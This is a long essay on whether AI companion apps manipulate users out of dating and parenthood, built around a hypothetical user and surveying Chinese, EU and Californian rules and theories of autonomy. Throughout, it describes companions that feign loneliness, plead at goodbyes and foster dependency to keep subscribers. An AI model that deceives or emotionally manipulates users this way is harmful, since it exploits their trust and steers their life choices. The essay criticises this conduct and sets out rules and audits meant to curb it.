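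Several of Mara's complaints don't depend on finding a neutral level of parenthood. The dating service misled her about how many suitable people there were, and we can judge that by what it led her to expect. The childcare forms are excessive if they deter parents more than any purpose they serve could justify. When the companion keeps her in on a Friday, we can judge that against the plan she made on Sunday. The baseline problem is most serious for the missing homes, because that complaint depends on what the city owes people who want families. That is a political question, and using planning software that maximises rent per square metre would in effect settle it without debate.

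Evidence of manipulation would have to come from how the environment influenced people, such as evidence about a dating service's ranking rules or the purpose of a form, not from whether they had children. Without an agreed baseline, people may be tempted to infer manipulation from the result alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this, citing the writer Sarah Skwire, who criticised two economists for suspecting manipulation wherever poorer consumers bought things the economists thought unwise. A government alarmed by empty schools could make the same mistake about single people, and an antinatalist could make it about parents who live on an estate full of playgrounds.

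## What do current rules on manipulative AI forbid?

If Mara complained to a regulator about the message that kept her at home, her chances of success would depend on where she lived. China restricts AI companions that make people dependent, the European Union bans manipulative AI only when it is likely to cause significant harm, and California mainly protects minors and people at risk of suicide. None of these laws mentions birth rates.

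### China's rules on companions

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other government bodies issued Interim Measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that don't offer such interaction.

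Two of the bans in Article 8 are directly relevant to Mara. A provider may not pander to users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships. It also may not use psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Under Article 10, a service may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.

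Mara might still lose her case. Read literally, the first ban protects only relationships that users already have, and her companion kept her from forming one. The woman whose companion expressed resentment of her boyfriend would have a stronger case. Under Article 10, a company that optimizes for retention could argue that replacing social contact was a side effect, not its goal.

Article 19 is much easier to apply. Providers must offer a simple way out and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. They may not obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation. This seems to rule out several of the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded in an audit of goodbyes, and an inspector could check for them without deciding whether anyone was manipulated. But it wouldn't cover a message sent while Mara is getting dressed, because she isn't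 trying to leave the app.

Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of dependence, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The law firm summary *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but the rules apply it to everyone.

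The strictest rules concern minors. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and parental controls.

If a user becomes extremely upset, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or is losing a large amount of money, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

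Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people spend on the service, but the listed items don't include whether they see less of their friends. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered. Authorities can also stop a service altogether, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

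### Did China do this to raise the birth rate?

The text doesn't mention births or marriage. Its stated purposes are the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. An official of the regulator spoke of minors' mental well-being, data security and bias, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The state news agency Xinhua (2026) mentioned emotional dependency. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also described the draft's targets as addiction and other psychological harms.

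The claim that the rules have a demographic motive comes from analysts and headlines. The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) presents it as a second aim of the rules and notes that China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running. Its main evidence is a remark by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie. He said that the authorities dislike the idea of many people having deep relationships with chatbots "that could take them out of the marriage market", and in the same sentence he listed psychological harm, addiction and dependency. He then asked whether one could imagine 15 million Chinese women having no children because their partner is a chatbot, but he was asking about the future, not giving an estimate. Compton's *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Fox Business, 2026) makes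 a similar connection. Fortune (2026) suggested a different worry, the suicides of chatbot users in the United States.

Sheehan's inference is reasonable, since the Chinese government openly wants more births and pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. But the rules would be an odd way to raise the birth rate, because they ban virtual partners for people under 18 and not for adults of marrying age. They also encourage companionship services for the elderly. Some officials may have supported the rules because of the birth rate, and others for unrelated reasons.

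### How companies responded

The largest companies went further than the text required. ByteDance's Doubao, a chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen both closed the feature that let people create their own AI personas, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that the companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. Closing a side feature was probably safer than putting services with hundreds of millions of users at risk.

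Some companions remained available. Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a separate companion app that ByteDance also owns. Other apps reported an influx of users and began checking their identity documents, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. A user named Li, who still missed the companion, told Fortune that losing it felt as if their parents had forced the two of them apart. Whether people who lost a companion went on more dates is unknown, but researchers could use the shutdown to find out, since it affected millions of people at a time they didn't choose.

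### The European test

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A complainant has to show that a technique distorts behavior and that the distortion leads to significant harm.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The message to Mara isn't subliminal, because she can read it. "Purposefully" seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate her, which would exclude a line that software picked after automatic tests. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, the word also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or users' feedback without any human intending it. The message is also arguably deceptive, because it suggests a loneliness that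 nobody feels.

The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A system that has this effect meets the condition even if the effect wasn't its objective. Mara cancelled a date she had planned to go on, so her decision changed. An impaired ability to make an informed decision is harder to show, because guilt may have led her to cancel without leaving her any less informed.

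Harm is the hardest part to establish. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mention damage to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and allow for harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines suggest weighing how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. One lost evening would not count as significant harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, even though it covers accumulated harm, because each conversation can seem insignificant.

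Years of postponed partnership could count as psychological harm if they deprived Mara of something she wanted. If a companion's tactics delayed her search until she could no longer conceive, she would have permanently lost something she had planned for, and her grief could be severe and lasting. If she later felt no regret, it would be much harder to say what the harm was. Being single isn't itself an injury, and a regulator who treated it as one would insult many people who are content to be single.

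She would also have to show that the tactics kept her from leaving for a partner. In the earlier invented example, 203 of 1,000 users of a clinging companion app left for a partner within a year, 156 fewer than on an ordinary app. For any one of the 797 who didn't, the chance that the clinging was the reason is about one in five. A court that required this to be more likely than not would reject every individual claim, even though the app had kept 156 people from leaving.

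Article 5 also covers practices "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm to a group of persons, so a regulator could avoid this problem by relying on a comparison between two versions of the app. It would still have to persuade a court that enough of the 156 people suffered significantly, even though some of them will have met a partner a few months later.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique, if this materially distorts behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A teenager or a confused elderly widower could rely on it. It may not protect Mara, who is 29, healthy and employed, because it isn't clear that loneliness alone counts as a "specific social situation".

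Neither ban would do much about planning software that approves too few family homes in her city, because the software takes away an option without impairing anyone's ability to decide. The bans are more likely to cover a dating service that calls a poor list of people her "best matches", though ordinary consumer law against misleading customers might be simpler to use.

### American state laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that several other state legislatures have passed laws on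 disclosure and user safety. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome, but an executive order can't repeal them.

An earlier draft of the California bill came closer to addressing Mara's problem. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging greater engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

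| | China | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Always | Unless it is obvious | If a reasonable person could be misled |
| Reminders during long sessions | Every two hours | No rule | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Easy exit from a conversation | Required | No specific rule | No rule |
| Virtual partners for minors | Banned | No specific ban | Allowed, with limits on sexual content |
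| Making adults dependent | Banned if it damages real relationships | Banned only under the tests in Article 5 | No rule |

The EU's disclosure duty, which was due to start on 2 August 2026, would do little for Mara, who has always known that her companion is a program. *Manipulation and the AI Act* cites growing evidence that disclosure can even deepen people's trust in a system. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that American regulators have also identified emotional dependency as a risk, but that China's rules target dependency itself, regardless of what a chatbot says.

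### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein proposes a more general protection in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. He argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and that the law should gradually enforce part of that right. He sees manipulation as a kind of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity to reflect and choose. He thinks it's wrong partly because it insults them, and partly because it replaces their decision with that of an outsider who usually knows less about their lives.

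Sunstein would start by banning particular manipulative practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their clear consent. In an earlier article he compared these to theft. If a trial subscription quietly turns into one that costs £10 a month, and the customer notices after two years, the company has taken £240 that she never knowingly agreed to pay. He doesn't want a law that simply says "do not manipulate", because it would be too vague for anyone to know how to obey it, and broad enough to threaten ordinary advertising and perhaps flirting.

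The comparison to theft fits the woman who had to pay to make up with her AI boyfriend after an argument. It fits Mara less well, because the company took an evening from her and she could see that happening. Her possible loss of a family is far more serious than the loss of £240, but no company has gained what she lost, so "theft" isn't quite the right word. A right that at first covered only money and subscriptions would probably be slow to cover her case.

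Sunstein's moral right not to be manipulated also holds against governments. An official who wants to manipulate Mara into motherhood knows no more about her life than a company that wants to keep her online.

### Steering people toward parenthood

Governments use different methods to encourage births, and most aren't manipulative. China's payment to parents is an offer. Since January 2026, China has also charged 13 per cent value-added tax on condoms and other contraceptives, which were previously exempt. The tax makes avoiding pregnancy slightly more expensive, and people can object to it, but the government announced it openly and it doesn't work by confusing anyone.

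Italy's health ministry came closer to manipulation in 2016, when it promoted a "Fertility Day" with a picture of a woman holding an hourglass and a caption saying that beauty has no age but fertility does. It withdrew the image after an outcry. The claim about fertility was true and readers knew who was making it, but the image gave a woman of 35 no figures she could use and seemed designed mainly to alarm her.

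Now suppose a ministry pays the company behind Mara's companion to have it encourage her to have children. On evenings when her messages suggest that she is feeling low, the companion tells her that it feels sad to think of her alone at sixty. It doesn't feel sad, just as it didn't feel lonely before. It is again exploiting her kindness and her fear, and the message would be just as manipulative if she later had three children and adored them.

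The AI Act would treat the two cases alike, since Article 5 also applies to public authorities. If losing the chance to have a child can be a significant harm to someone who wanted one, so can having a child because of manipulation, for someone who didn't. Parenthood is also irreversible and lasts longer than most things a chatbot could talk someone into. A regulator who recognized only the first kind of harm would be enforcing a population policy that favors births.

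### Does calling a choice manipulated override it?

Sarah Skwire's criticism of the two economists who saw manipulation behind poorer people's purchases also applies here. Officials who believe a choice was manipulated may feel entitled to ignore it. If a woman says she is happy with her AI boyfriend and doesn't want children, an official could reply that the app made her say so, and treat anything she says in her defence as further evidence of manipulation. Few people would dismiss a married couple's choice this way, although advertising and relatives also influence people to marry.

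Arguably, a rule can restrict manipulation without restricting the user's choices. If the law bans AI companions from pleading when a user says goodbye, a woman can still keep her AI boyfriend, talk to him all night and never go on a date, and nobody has to decide whether her choice is authentic. Laws against false advertising similarly stop sellers from lying but leave customers free to buy the product.

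This answer is good, but it works better for some rules than for others. Li chose to keep a companion, but it is now gone. The Chinese text didn't require its removal, but a vague rule with a severe penalty can lead companies to withdraw a product that many users like when they could have removed only a tactic. Some people also enjoy a possessive character in a role-play, as they might enjoy a jealous hero in a novel. A rule could let users turn such behavior on, and off just as easily, while forbidding companies to make it the default.

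China's ban on manipulation refers to "unreasonable" decisions, so somebody has to judge which decisions are reasonable, and an official worried about low birth rates might judge staying single unreasonable. The European test is whether people would have decided differently without the distortion. That is difficult to prove, but it doesn't require the regulator to have a view on how Mara should live.

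### A rule aimed at manipulation

A design rule could avoid that judgement by regulating what the company does, regardless of the effect on the birth rate. China's rule on exits is a good start. When a user says goodbye, the companion could answer once, without a plea or a teasing hint, and then stop. The rule should also cover messages sent outside a conversation, or companies will send the plea later as a notification.

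The next requirement is that the company not reward its software for isolating people. It could exclude messages that users send after saying goodbye from its training data, and stop counting a user who leaves for a partner as a failure. In the invented example, the clinging version scored better because it cut departures for a partner from 5 to 2.5 per cent a month. If the company counted only other departures, both versions would lose 5 per cent a month and the score would no longer favour clinging. The company would need to ask people why they were leaving, and some wouldn't say. Changing the score also wouldn't be enough by itself, because a companion could still increase the time users spend with it by keeping them away from their friends.

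Disclosure should cover the company's interest as well as the fact that the companion is a machine. Disclosure can't replace the limits on what the companion may do, because a plea can still make a user feel guilty even if they know why the company's software produced it.

Outside auditors could then check the result by sending each app the message "I have a date tonight" a thousand times and "I have an early meeting tomorrow" a thousand times. If 37 per cent of the replies to the first message contained a plea, and 31 per cent of the replies to the second, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 200 audits. With 200 replies to each message, the same gap would occur by chance in about one in five audits, so a small audit could easily miss the bias.

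The auditors should also run the opposite test. In some conversations they would tell the companion that the user has decided to have a child, and in others that she has decided not to. A company would fail if its companion argued only against the decision not to have a child, even if its government approved of the result.

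## When is a choice to stay single or childless free enough?

Rules can forbid companion apps from pleading with users not to leave, and nobody has to judge how those users ought to live. But whether a childless future would be voluntary depends on how freely each person came to be childless.

Suppose Mara is now 45 and has kept her companion for fifteen years. In that time she cancelled about a hundred dates, many after messages like the one about being lonely, and eventually she stopped arranging dates. She never decided against having a child. She likes her work, sees her friends at weekends, and says she is glad her life turned out as it did.

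She cancelled the dates in her thirties, and her reasons could have been good or bad, however content she is at 45. Her contentment therefore doesn't prove that she chose freely, but we shouldn't be quick to dismiss it as the companion's doing either.

### Whose choice was it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means acting on desires that are really one's own. Mara is plainly competent, so the dispute is about authenticity.

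People have desires about which of their desires should move them. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is someone's own if she wholeheartedly wants to act on it. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, so he acts against his own will when he takes it. At 45 Mara spends her evenings with the companion and has no wish to be different, so by Frankfurt's test her desire to stay in is her own. At 32 she sometimes stayed in while wishing she were keener to go out, and on those evenings she resembled the unwilling addict.

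Awkwardly, this means that the companion's influence would have undermined her autonomy if it had left her torn, but did not because it went on until she no longer minded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses a similar case, the philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. She seems to identify with her deference wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt would apparently have to call her autonomous.

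Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar theory, added that the reflection itself must be free of manipulation. Mara may fail this test. When she wondered whether she was spending too much time at home, she discussed it with the companion, whose answers may have influenced her conclusion if the company had tuned them to keep her subscribed. Critics of Frankfurt raise the general problem that manipulation may distort a person's reflection on her desires as much as the desires themselves, and any further reflection would need checking too.

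John Christman answers by looking at how the desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing distorted her judgement. One could show Mara the company's records of the messages it tested and the dates she cancelled after receiving them. She might be appalled and feel that somebody else had decided how she spent her thirties, or she might say that she would have stayed in anyway. On Christman's view, her reaction matters a great deal, provided she can think it over away from the companion.

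She might also not know what to think. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler, 2012) describes a dog lover whose spouse, a neuroscientist who hates dogs, secretly implants desires that make the dog lover wholeheartedly give up the family schnauzer. The dog lover would be unsettled to find this out, but the new desires fit with all the others, so there is nothing obvious to judge them by. The paper contrasts this with a brain in a vat that believes it is choosing pancakes every morning. Once it learns that there are no pancakes, it has no reason to choose them.

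If Mara stayed in because she half believed that the companion would suffer, she is like the brain in the vat, and learning the truth would remove her reason for staying in. If years of good company gave her a taste for quiet evenings, she is more like the dog's former owner, because she can't decide whether to keep that taste just by learning where it came from.

Joseph Raz thought that an autonomous life also depends on a person's circumstances. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that it requires an adequate range of options, as well as independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. The man's life isn't autonomous because his options are too limited. But an adequate range need not include any particular option. Mara's city could make family life hard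 to reach and still leave her plenty of worthwhile lives to choose from. Her complaint about housing would then concern fairness more than autonomy. The manipulative messages count against her independence however many options she has.

Feminist philosophers have developed relational theories, which give other people a larger part in autonomy. On causal versions, relationships can build or stunt the abilities people need to govern themselves. Friends who tell Mara she is being unfair to a man she met last week give her practice in defending or revising her judgement, but a companion trained to please her may not. On constitutive versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that people are autonomous only if they have actual power over the important matters in their lives. Mara has that power over her work and money, but her closest relationship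 depends on a company that could change the companion's character overnight. Some theorists also require self-respect, which Mara would lack if the companion had persuaded her that no man would want her.

Uma Narayan requires much less. She counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. By this standard, Mara chose freely throughout, and so does nearly everyone.

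Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different things, either whether a person is autonomous in general or whether she made a particular choice freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a smoker can be autonomous in general and still be helpless about cigarettes. Mara can be capable of running her life, and entitled to have others treat her that way, even if she did not freely choose some of those evenings at home.

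### Sour grapes

In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what seems available. The fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them anyway. Elster was describing an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have, and he distinguished it from losing interest in the grapes after learning something new about them.

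Later writers applied the idea to lifelong habits and to oppression. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of what women have to put up with. Ann Cudd uses the term "deformed desires" for cases where oppressed people come to want what oppresses them.

Nobody has beaten Mara or kept her poor. But at 45 she is very unlikely to conceive and says she doesn't want a child, which at least looks like adaptation, where people stop wanting what they can't have. To find out whether it is, one would first ask when she stopped wanting a child. Adaptation is the likelier explanation if she lost interest at 43, the week after a doctor told her that her chances were poor, but not if she lost interest at 34, when she could probably still have conceived.

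How Mara talks about children would also be evidence. Elster suggested that adaptation typically works by devaluing the option one can't have, whereas people who deliberately come to terms with their situation tend to find more to value in what they do have. If Mara used to enjoy her nieces and now says that all children are tedious, that looks like adaptation. If a friend asked her to help raise a baby and the old longing came back within days, it had probably been there all along. None of this would be conclusive, since people's tastes change with age, and she might come to love that particular baby.

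A woman's contentment with being childless may be good for her even if it is adaptive, meaning that her wishes adjusted to her circumstances. A couple who can't conceive but build a happy life together have also adapted, and they are better off for it. But adaptive contentment can't show that a woman freely gave up the chance of a child, because she would probably feel much the same if she had lost that chance through illness. So a company accused of manipulating customers into childlessness can't defend itself by showing that they are content at 45.

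The philosopher Serene Khader warns against using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what people say they want. In her account, a preference should worry us if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and the person formed it in bad conditions and would probably give it up in better ones. Khader does not assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. Mara's preference might not meet this definition, since people can flourish without children.

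Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) objects to theories that make decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism, which means interfering with them against their will for their own good. If oppressed women by definition lack autonomy, those in the worst conditions have the least protection from people who want to make their decisions for them.

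Narayan makes a related point about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion. The women know that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. Treating them as dupes would be insulting when they can describe the bargain themselves. Mara may have made a bargain too, accepting that she would probably have no family in return for fewer disappointments. One could learn more by asking her what she thinks she gave up and got in return than by diagnosing her from her age and her subscription.

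### Can anyone make an informed choice about a first child?

Suppose Mara had never had a companion and had thought hard about motherhood at 35. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that she still couldn't have decided rationally in the way people usually recommend. The argument runs:

1. People are supposed to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them.
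2. To choose rationally on that basis, they need at least a rough idea of how good or bad it would be.
3. Having a first child is unlike any earlier experience, so nobody knows what it is like beforehand.
4. They therefore can't put even a rough value on it.
5. So nobody can rationally choose on this basis, either for a child or against one.

Paul compares prospective parents to the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. The scientist learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. Having a first child is usually personally transformative as well, because it changes what the parent cares about.

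Knowing that most people love being parents and some don't isn't enough to decide whether to have a child, because the choice also depends on how much one would love or hate it. Suppose Mara thought she had a 70 per cent chance of loving it and a 30 per cent chance of hating it. If loving it were worth +10 to her and hating it −10, the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and she should have a child. If hating it were worth −40, the expected value would be −5, and she should not. Paul argues that she can't tell how intense either experience would be until she has had it.

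*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) makes three objections. Many people have looked after younger siblings, nieces or nephews, so they have some idea of what parenthood is like. People deciding whether to have a second or third child already know what it is like. And anyone can learn from the experience of others, because people are alike in many ways.

The point about second children is right but doesn't help Mara, who has no children. Paul replies to the point about nephews that changing a nephew's nappy teaches people how to change nappies, not what it is like to have their own child. The evidence Paul cites about other people's experience is mixed. By many measures, parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average, while people who never had children are about as satisfied as those whose children have left home. It would also be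 strange to go by averages alone. Paul imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of such findings, as though her own feelings were irrelevant.

But people can combine the two by using what they know about themselves to judge which parents they resemble. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, a reply to Paul, defends the possibility of reasonable expectations in its title. The step from 3 to 4 looks too strong, because someone who has never broken a leg can reasonably avoid breaking one without knowing what it is like.

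If Paul is right, though, a voluntary choice can't require knowing what parenthood would be like, since by that standard no choice about having a first child has ever been voluntary. The "adequate understanding" that a voluntary choice requires must mean something more modest, such as knowing how quickly fertility declines, what the realistic alternatives are, and who is trying to influence the decision. Mara didn't know about the company's tests, and someone could have told her. A companion that assured her she would hate motherhood, or a ministry that promised she would love it, would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

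Fifteen years with a companion may be transformative too. At 30 Mara couldn't know what that would be like, and at 45 she judges it with preferences it helped form. Paul notes that having a child can change parents' preferences so that they are glad they had it. So Mara might have been glad at 45 whether she had become a mother or a companion user, and her gladness wouldn't show that she had chosen freely at 30.

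### Buss and the seducer

Sarah Buss would say that the cancelled dates were Mara's own choices, even if she was manipulated. As Martin and Strudler set out the main argument, people act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances, and deception doesn't stop them from doing that. So whatever is wrong with deception, it doesn't undermine autonomy. Buss takes the same view of manipulation, which usually relies on the victim making a choice. When Mara read the message and stayed in, she thought she had a good enough reason.

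Buss also argues that autonomous people would not want to be free of all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable, especially in courtship. People dress up, hide their nerves and wait a day before answering a message, and few lovers would want all of this to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation suggests a reply. Even if a false belief leaves people's values and reasoning intact, it makes them less able to achieve what they have chosen to pursue, and one can reasonably call that a loss of autonomy. Martin and Strudler develop a similar reply using one of Buss's examples, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes gets Cordelia to fall in love with him by deceiving her about his love and his plans, then abandons her. She believes she has freely committed herself to the man she wants, but no such man exists.

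Not every mistake has this effect. If Columbus sailed west to reach India, he was badly wrong about what he would find, but he knew he was taking a gamble. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper someone's factual error about a choice, the less autonomous the choice is, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Trust makes the loss of autonomy worse, because Cordelia relied on Johannes to tell her the truth about himself, which gave him some control over her decision.

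Mara's ignorance of the tests was not her fault, but it's hard to say how mistaken she was. She always knew the companion was a program, so she was less deceived than Cordelia. But she trusted it for far longer, and told it things the company could use to keep her at home.

The point about courtship is somewhat persuasive. Tillman argues in *Ethical Seduction* that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself, and that engaging someone's latent desires indirectly, without appealing to reason, can be ethical. Martin and Strudler accept some deceptive seduction. But Eric Cave argues in *Sexual liberalism and seduction* that some seduction is presumptively immoral even when it doesn't involve force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation.

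Even if we accept some manipulation between lovers, we need not accept it from companies. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale personal relationships, though it still limits what people may do in them. A man who courts Mara can get hurt, and she can play the same games with him, but neither is true of a company that tests lines on thousands of users. Buss's argument may excuse a lot of flirting by an AI companion that Mara chose for romance, but it gives much less support to a message that the company's software selected to keep her home when she was about to go out.

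Buss may still be right that staying in was Mara's choice, but Mara has grounds to complain about the message if she wouldn't have stayed in without it.

### Everyone is shaped by something

If Mara had never installed an AI companion, other things would still have shaped her wishes. Her aunts wanted babies in the family, she had learned from films to expect one great love, and advertisers used both to sell things. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The parity objection is that if influence makes a choice unfree, then no choice is free, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to single out AI.

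The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the global kind discussed in debates about free will, such as a neuroscientist reprogramming someone's whole mind. Someone reprogrammed this way isn't free, and some philosophers conclude that nobody is free in a deterministic world, because earlier causes fix everyone's choices just as firmly. Mara's companion affected particular evenings and left most of her beliefs and values alone, so she could still object to what it was doing. Ordinary manipulation can therefore be worse than ordinary influence without implying that nobody is free.

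A popular companion could push millions of people in the same direction, and this is the difference people usually mention first. Scale matters a great deal for a population, but Mara's own choice was no less free because strangers received the same message. It affects her mainly by reducing the variety of views she hears. Her aunts say one thing and her friends another, so their influences partly cancel out. If all her friends had companions that favoured staying in, she would hear less of the case for going out.

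Unlike a film, a companion can also adapt to her. If she hesitates when it sounds hurt, it can use that tone again. Spouses and good salespeople do this too, though few have a record of every conversation. It's uncertain how much this matters, since personalization added little in the experiments on political opinions.

Purpose seems more important. Mara's aunts want her to be happy, even if their idea of happiness is narrow, whereas the company wants her to stay subscribed. This difference groups a companion tuned for retention with a manipulative advertiser or a jealous flatmate, but not with an AI adviser designed to help her think. The parity objection is therefore partly right, because whatever counts against the companion also counts against people who behave the same way.

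Influences also differ in how easily people can resist them, which depends on whether they notice the influence, whether they can argue with it and how hard it is to get away. Mara could easily have deleted the companion in the first week, but after fifteen years, deleting it might feel like a bereavement. Because resisting became harder the longer she used it, her failure to leave at 45 is weak evidence of whether she wanted to stay at 32.

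A harder case is Ines, a hypothetical woman whose parents gave her an AI companion when she was four. At 25 she doesn't want a partner or children. Unlike Mara, she never did, so nobody could have deflected an earlier wish for a family. She passes Frankfurt's test easily. Christman's test would require her to reflect on how she came to be this way, but the companion helped teach her how to reflect.

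A defender of parity can answer that this is true of every child. Parents choose their children's first language and often their religion, and the philosopher Annette Baier wrote that persons are "heirs to other persons who formed and cared for them". But an upbringing can prepare a child to question it and eventually leave home. Most parents expect their children to move out, and grandparents, teachers and other children show them different ways to live. A company that earns money from Ines's attention has no such reason to prepare her for life without its product.

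If her companion argued with her, encouraged her to make friends and gradually became less necessary, her lack of interest in a partner is as much her own as anyone's preferences are. If it kept her away from other children, she has a stronger complaint than Mara, though she may be less able to see it. No one has yet grown up with a companion of this kind, so there is no evidence about which case would be typical.

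### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes basic autonomy as a threshold that most adults pass. Respecting people above it generally means letting them make their own mistakes, even if outside pressures influence them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1986 that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more fully voluntary it should be before others stand back. Many doctors similarly check a patient's understanding more carefully when she refuses a life-saving operation than when she refuses a flu jab. Ending up childless is irreversible and affects decades of a person's life, so on Feinberg's view the choice to stay childless should meet a high standard.

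But Mara never made that choice. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each date had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a partner with whom she would have had a child. With a hundred dates ahead of her, her chance was 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Cancelling one date lowered it by about a quarter of a percentage point, and she could always arrange another, but cancelling all of them reduced it to zero. A standard that rises with the stakes would be very low for each cancellation and very high for all of them together, but she never considered them together. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called making a major change in this way "drifting".

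If the high standard applies to the whole fifteen years, Mara's childlessness was voluntary only if she at some point faced the question of whether to have children and answered it. Many parents would fail this standard too. Some had a child by accident, and others had one because all their friends were having children. Parenthood is at least as irreversible as childlessness, so applying the standard only to childless people would be biased against them, and applying it to everybody would count a large share of births as insufficiently voluntary.

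A variable standard is also easy to abuse. Critics in medical ethics object that it lets a doctor accept a patient's competence when she agrees to treatment and question it when she refuses. An official who wants more births could use it in the same way to question choices to stay single or childless.

There is a better case for requiring more of whoever does the influencing. A surgeon has to take more care over an amputation than over removing a wart, but the patient doesn't have to be any wiser. Mara saw one evening at a time, while the company had a record of all the cancelled dates and of her saying that she wanted a child someday. The more she stood to lose, the less excuse the company had for sending another plea. It could instead have shown her the record when she was 35 and asked whether this was what she wanted. If she had said yes, she would have been deciding while she still had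 an alternative.

### Whose complaint is it?

Suppose everyone agrees that the company manipulated Mara out of many of those evenings. She can reasonably demand that it stop, tell her what it did and perhaps compensate her. That doesn't entitle anyone else to overrule her. If a dealer tricks a woman into buying a car, the law generally lets her choose whether to cancel the sale or keep the car. A neighbour who thinks she needs a bigger one can't make that choice for her.

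The same would be true if she were 38 and could still conceive. Officials who thought the company had manipulated her could make it stop sending the messages, tell her about the tests and offer to pay for fertility treatment. They would then have to ask her what she wanted and accept her answer. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a relative used false information to frighten a patient into refusing an operation should correct the information and ask again, and can't simply operate.

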